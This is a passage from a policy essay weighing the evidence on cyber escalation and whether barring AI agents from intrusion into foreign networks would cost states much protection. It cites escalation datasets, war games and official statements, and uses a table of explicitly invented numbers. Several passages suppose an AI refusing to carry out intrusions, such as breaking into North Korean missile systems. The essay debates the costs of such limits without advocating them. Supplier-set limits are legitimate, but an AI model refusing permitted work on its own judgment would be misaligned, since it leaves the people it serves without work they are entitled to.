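The largest body of evidence on escalation comes from Brandon Valeriano and several co-authors, who have spent more than a decade recording cyber operations between rival states. A 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. About 33 percent of them (89) drew a cyber response within a year. Fifty-four of the responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Twenty-five of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations.

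Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 also involved diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the dataset that runs to 2020. According to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, this version contains 433 incidents, of which 61 percent were espionage and 10.7 percent did serious damage. The share that won concessions fell to 2.8 percent, or about 12 incidents. Few incidents reached five or six on a severity scale of one to ten, and none went higher.

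Valeriano and Jensen conclude that the United States should show restraint, by which they mean limited operations and no pre-emptive strikes on great powers. They do not propose banning intrusion. Most of the 11 concessions followed long American counterespionage campaigns, which presumably involved breaking into Russian and Chinese networks. The concession figures are also a poor test of defend forward, because an operation that disables a hacker's server for a week may succeed without winning any concession.

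In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard (now Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan attribute the low level of retaliation to how cyber weapons work. They argue that a state that wants to hit back may lack access to a suitable target, and that even with access, the effect may be small or uncertain. Leaders may also hesitate because an attack could expose access that their spies are using. Bombing in response would usually be disproportionate. They found two exceptions, an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019, and neither target was a state.

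Later events fit this account. Lonergan (2022) pointed out in *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* that hundreds of incidents between hostile states had never set off a war. North Korea, for example, had carried out major cyberattacks on South Korea at least four times, including one in 2013 that disrupted banks and broadcasters across the country.

Experiments support the same conclusion, but their results are easier to doubt. In war games about a dispute in the South China Sea, officers and students rarely used offensive cyber operations and often tried to calm the crisis, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). In the survey experiments that *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* summarises, people who chose a cyber response to a military crisis mostly did so to reduce tension. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works,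 criticised claims that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis as extrapolations from studies that were not designed to test them. War games are also limited because players know that nobody will die if they guess wrong.

The main worry is what happens in a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how Washington or Beijing might use force after finding an intruder who seemed to be preparing a major attack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that cyber capabilities can calm a rivalry in quiet periods by giving states a mild way to compete, but can make it more dangerous when war seems likely. Each side may then want to use its hidden access before the other does.

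Healey and Snyder add that great powers have avoided direct war of every kind in recent decades. The calm in cyberspace may simply reflect that, in which case it could disappear as relations worsen. They also think a rivalry is harder to keep within limits when each side wants to dominate than when both want a manageable competition, so American talk of dominance worries them.

Secrecy weakens all of this research. Valeriano and his colleagues can record only operations that somebody has discovered and publicly blamed on a state, so failures and easily detected attacks are probably over-represented. Their data would miss a secret operation that stopped an attack, as well as a secret act of revenge. It is also hard to tell whether one operation provoked another, because rivals who hack each other constantly will often do so again within a year regardless of any earlier operation. *Operationalizing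 cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules. It is fairly safe to say that known cyber operations have seldom led to armed conflict. It is much less clear whether forward operations reduce attacks, and therefore how much protection a state would lose by giving them up.

### What rivals would do in return

Critics of persistent engagement mostly agree with its supporters that rivals will keep breaking in. Healey and Snyder think President Putin believes he needs to disrupt the West to feel secure, and that President Xi believes he needs to steal technology and threaten American infrastructure. Hacking has brought both of them large gains at seemingly little risk. An American ban on intrusion would not change those incentives.

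The best counterexample is China's theft of business secrets. In 2013 Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, said publicly that it had become a key concern at every level of relations between the American and Chinese governments. China later cut such theft drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. Healey and Snyder call this one of the steepest drops in adversary activity and credit sustained political pressure. But the Cato Institute paper describes a mixture of covert retaliation and talks that led to an agreement in 2015, so it is hard to tell which part mattered most. The reduction also didn't cover all Chinese hacking, since Volt Typhoon was inside some American infrastructure networks by early 2019.

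Valeriano cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as another case of restraint, writing in a separate Cato Institute article that Russia had limited itself to operations meant to disrupt and spy, and had not launched the destructive campaign many people expected. Maschmeyer's theory suggests a less comforting explanation for such cases, that large and reliable attacks are hard to carry out. A rival held back only by difficulty may do more once AI makes the work easier. Maschmeyer expected AI to give attackers better control over large operations, but also to help defenders detect them.

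If rivals could see American restraint, they might still have a reason to match it. Healey and Snyder discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can do well with tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Tit for tat won a contest between strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980.

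The strategy depends on knowing what the other player just did. A Chinese official who finds no American intruder can't tell whether an AI refused to break in or broke in without being caught. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's missiles, but Healey and Snyder find it hard to imagine how similar arrangements could work in cyberspace. Even perfect restraint by Cyber Command might go unnoticed while spies, prosecutors and the Treasury continued their own work. Healey and Snyder think Beijing may count embarrassing stories in the American press as hostile acts.

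This supports the claim that rivals won't reward restraint, but it creates a similar difficulty for persistent engagement, whose operations are also hidden and deniable. A rival that can't recognise restraint will probably also struggle to tell that an attack was carefully limited. Healey and Caudill list clear signalling among five conditions the doctrine needs, and in 2020 they thought only leadership and trained forces might be in place. They noted that an adversary might not trust that the punishment would stop even if it complied.

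Restraint can also help even if it goes unrewarded. If an intrusion never happens, a rival can't find it and mistake it for preparation for war, whether or not the rival knows why it didn't happen. This benefit shrinks as human operators carry out more of the intrusions that the AI refuses. The state then loses less protection, but its restraint also reassures others less.

### Whether human operators are too slow

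Officials make their strongest claims about speed. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber units, said in August 2026 that AI agents had cut the time needed for reconnaissance and exploit development from months or years to "minutes and seconds", ExecutiveGov reported. Cyber Command says in its budget documents that it needs AI to identify and answer threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Its request for one such programme rose from $5 million for fiscal year 2026 to $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

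Human cyber operations are slow. Borghard and Lonergan explain that code runs instantly, but getting it to where it can do harm takes planning and a long search for access. Cyber Command's planners estimated around 2010 that finding and pinning down a target was the first 90 percent of the work, whether the aim was reconnaissance, defence or attack. The tools also expire quickly. In 2019 General Nakasone, then head of the command, said they "rarely last 6 months", whereas a bomb can remain useful for 15 years. A team that has to rebuild its tools twice a year would benefit greatly from an AI that can do it in an afternoon.

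If an AI were barred only from intrusion itself, it could still write the exploit and leave a person to run it. Having a person run it might add minutes or hours to an operation that used to take months. This would work well enough for a few important servers, but badly against thousands of hijacked routers or relay chains like Volt Typhoon's that disappear after each session, because the person might act too late. If the supplier also barred the AI from preparing intrusions, most of the old delay would return.

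Speed matters most when an attacker is already inside the defender's network, and the ban on aggression doesn't apply there. Hensley's four priorities are monitoring military networks, protecting the most critical ones, disrupting adversaries inside American networks, and adopting stronger security designs. None of these requires entering a foreign network, and neither does the Army's Griffin project.

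MeriTalk reported that people still checked all the work of the Army's agents in October, so the armed forces don't yet appear to trust agents to work alone even at home. If an intrusion already has to wait for a person to check the agent's work, having that person also run the final command adds little delay. That could change within a year or two if the Army relaxes its checks or if rivals let their own agents work unchecked. Attackers had no clear advantage in the small contest between attacking and defending agents, but it used a much weaker model than those now available.

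### An illustration with invented numbers

Nobody has published an estimate of how much protection intrusion provides, but a made-up example can show which assumptions matter. Suppose work on a state's own networks accounts for 70 percent of the harm its cyber defences avert, operations with permission for 20 percent, and intrusion for 10 percent. Suppose also that the ban allows entry under a court order, and that removing intrusion doesn't affect the other two.

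The loss is then intrusion's share multiplied by the fraction that human operators can't replace. The state loses 10 percent of its protection if they replace none of the intrusion, 5 percent if they replace half, and 2 percent if they replace 80 percent. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Humans replace none | Humans replace half | Humans replace 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
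| Original shares: 70% own networks, 20% permission, 10% intrusion | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Intrusion matters less: 85%, 10%, 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Intrusion matters more: 40%, 20%, 40% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Original shares, but the ban also forbids court-ordered clean-ups worth 5 of the 20 points | 15% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Original shares, but 10 of the 70 points depend on intelligence from intrusion | 20% | 10% | 4% |

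The loss can't exceed the share of protection that depends on intrusion, however fast AI becomes. With the original shares, a rival's speed could make human operators useless and raise the loss from 2 to 10 percent, but no further. Claims about machine speed therefore can't support the objection without evidence that intrusion accounts for a large part of defence, directly or through the intelligence it supplies.

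The original assumptions may be most wrong about that indirect contribution. If agents inside a Russian unit's server learn which flaw it plans to exploit, American companies can patch the flaw. The patch then counts as work on their own networks, even though it depended on an intrusion. An agency with access to classified records could trace how often this happens, which would be more useful than any general argument about offence and defence.

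Losing a small share of its protection can also matter a great deal to a state with good defences. Suppose attacks would do 100 units of harm if nobody resisted. If defences avert 50 units, losing 10 percent of that protection raises the harm from 50 to 55, an increase of a tenth. If they avert 90 units, the same 10 percent loss raises the harm from 10 to 19, nearly doubling it. Supporters of the objection would be right to ask about harm suffered as well as protection lost.

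They could add that averages hide rare disasters. Intrusion might contribute little in most years and then provide the only warning of an attack on the power grid. But a government that stopped developing AI for intrusion could spend the money on defensive work inside its own networks. If that raised the work's contribution by a tenth, from 70 to 77, it would recover 7 of the 10 points lost if human operators took over none of the intrusion.

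### Missile launchers and hackers' servers

A state defending against missiles faces a similar choice. It can try to shoot down a missile in flight, which resembles stopping an attack on its own network, or destroy the launcher before it fires, which resembles disabling a hacker's server. Waiting is much more dangerous with missiles, because an interceptor works only once and may miss, and one nuclear warhead can destroy a city. In cyberspace, a software patch can protect every machine that installs it, and a single failure usually means stolen data or days of disruption.

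Bombing a missile launcher on another state's territory also differs legally from wiping a hacker's server. It is a use of armed force, and governments disagree about how imminent an attack must be before such a strike counts as self-defence. An AI barred from aggression might have to refuse to bomb the launcher, but it could still wipe the server. The objection to a ban on aggression is therefore weaker in cyberspace than for missiles.

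The objection is stronger against a ban on intrusion. Persistence theorists argue in The National Interest that nuclear security comes from not acting while threatening an assured response, that conventional security depends on occasional action, and that constant action is advantageous in cyberspace. A state can go decades without deciding whether to bomb a launcher, but Cyber Command wants access to foreign networks every day. The ban would therefore apply constantly, and many small losses could add up.

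Whether the harm from restraint accumulates depends on which operations the state gives up. Stolen aircraft designs can't be made secret again, so the harm from failing to prevent thefts can build up over the years. The benefit of disabling a criminal's server often fades, as it did within days for TrickBot, so a state that gives up such operations loses some relief each time but doesn't fall steadily further behind.

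Mistakes are also usually easier to undo in cyberspace. If an agent suspends the wrong program on a server, the server's operators may be able to restart it, but nobody can undo an airstrike on the wrong building. Supporters of intrusion can reasonably argue that this makes a strict ban less necessary. Their opponents can point to NotPetya, which spread beyond the control of the people who released it, and to hidden access in power grids, where one command could endanger many lives. Those cases are exceptions, but an AI may not be able to tell when it is working on one.

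Cyber operations can sometimes help defend against physical attack. Under President Obama, the United States used them against the command and guidance systems of North Korean missiles before or during test launches. According to the Cato Institute paper, these operations failed to halt the weapons programme but avoided escalation. An AI barred from intrusion would have refused to help break into those systems. If North Korea were preparing to fire at a city, that refusal could leave a president to choose between relying on interceptors and bombing the launcher. In such a case, a ban on intrusion could do far more harm than it does against ordinary hackers, and could make a more violent response more likely.
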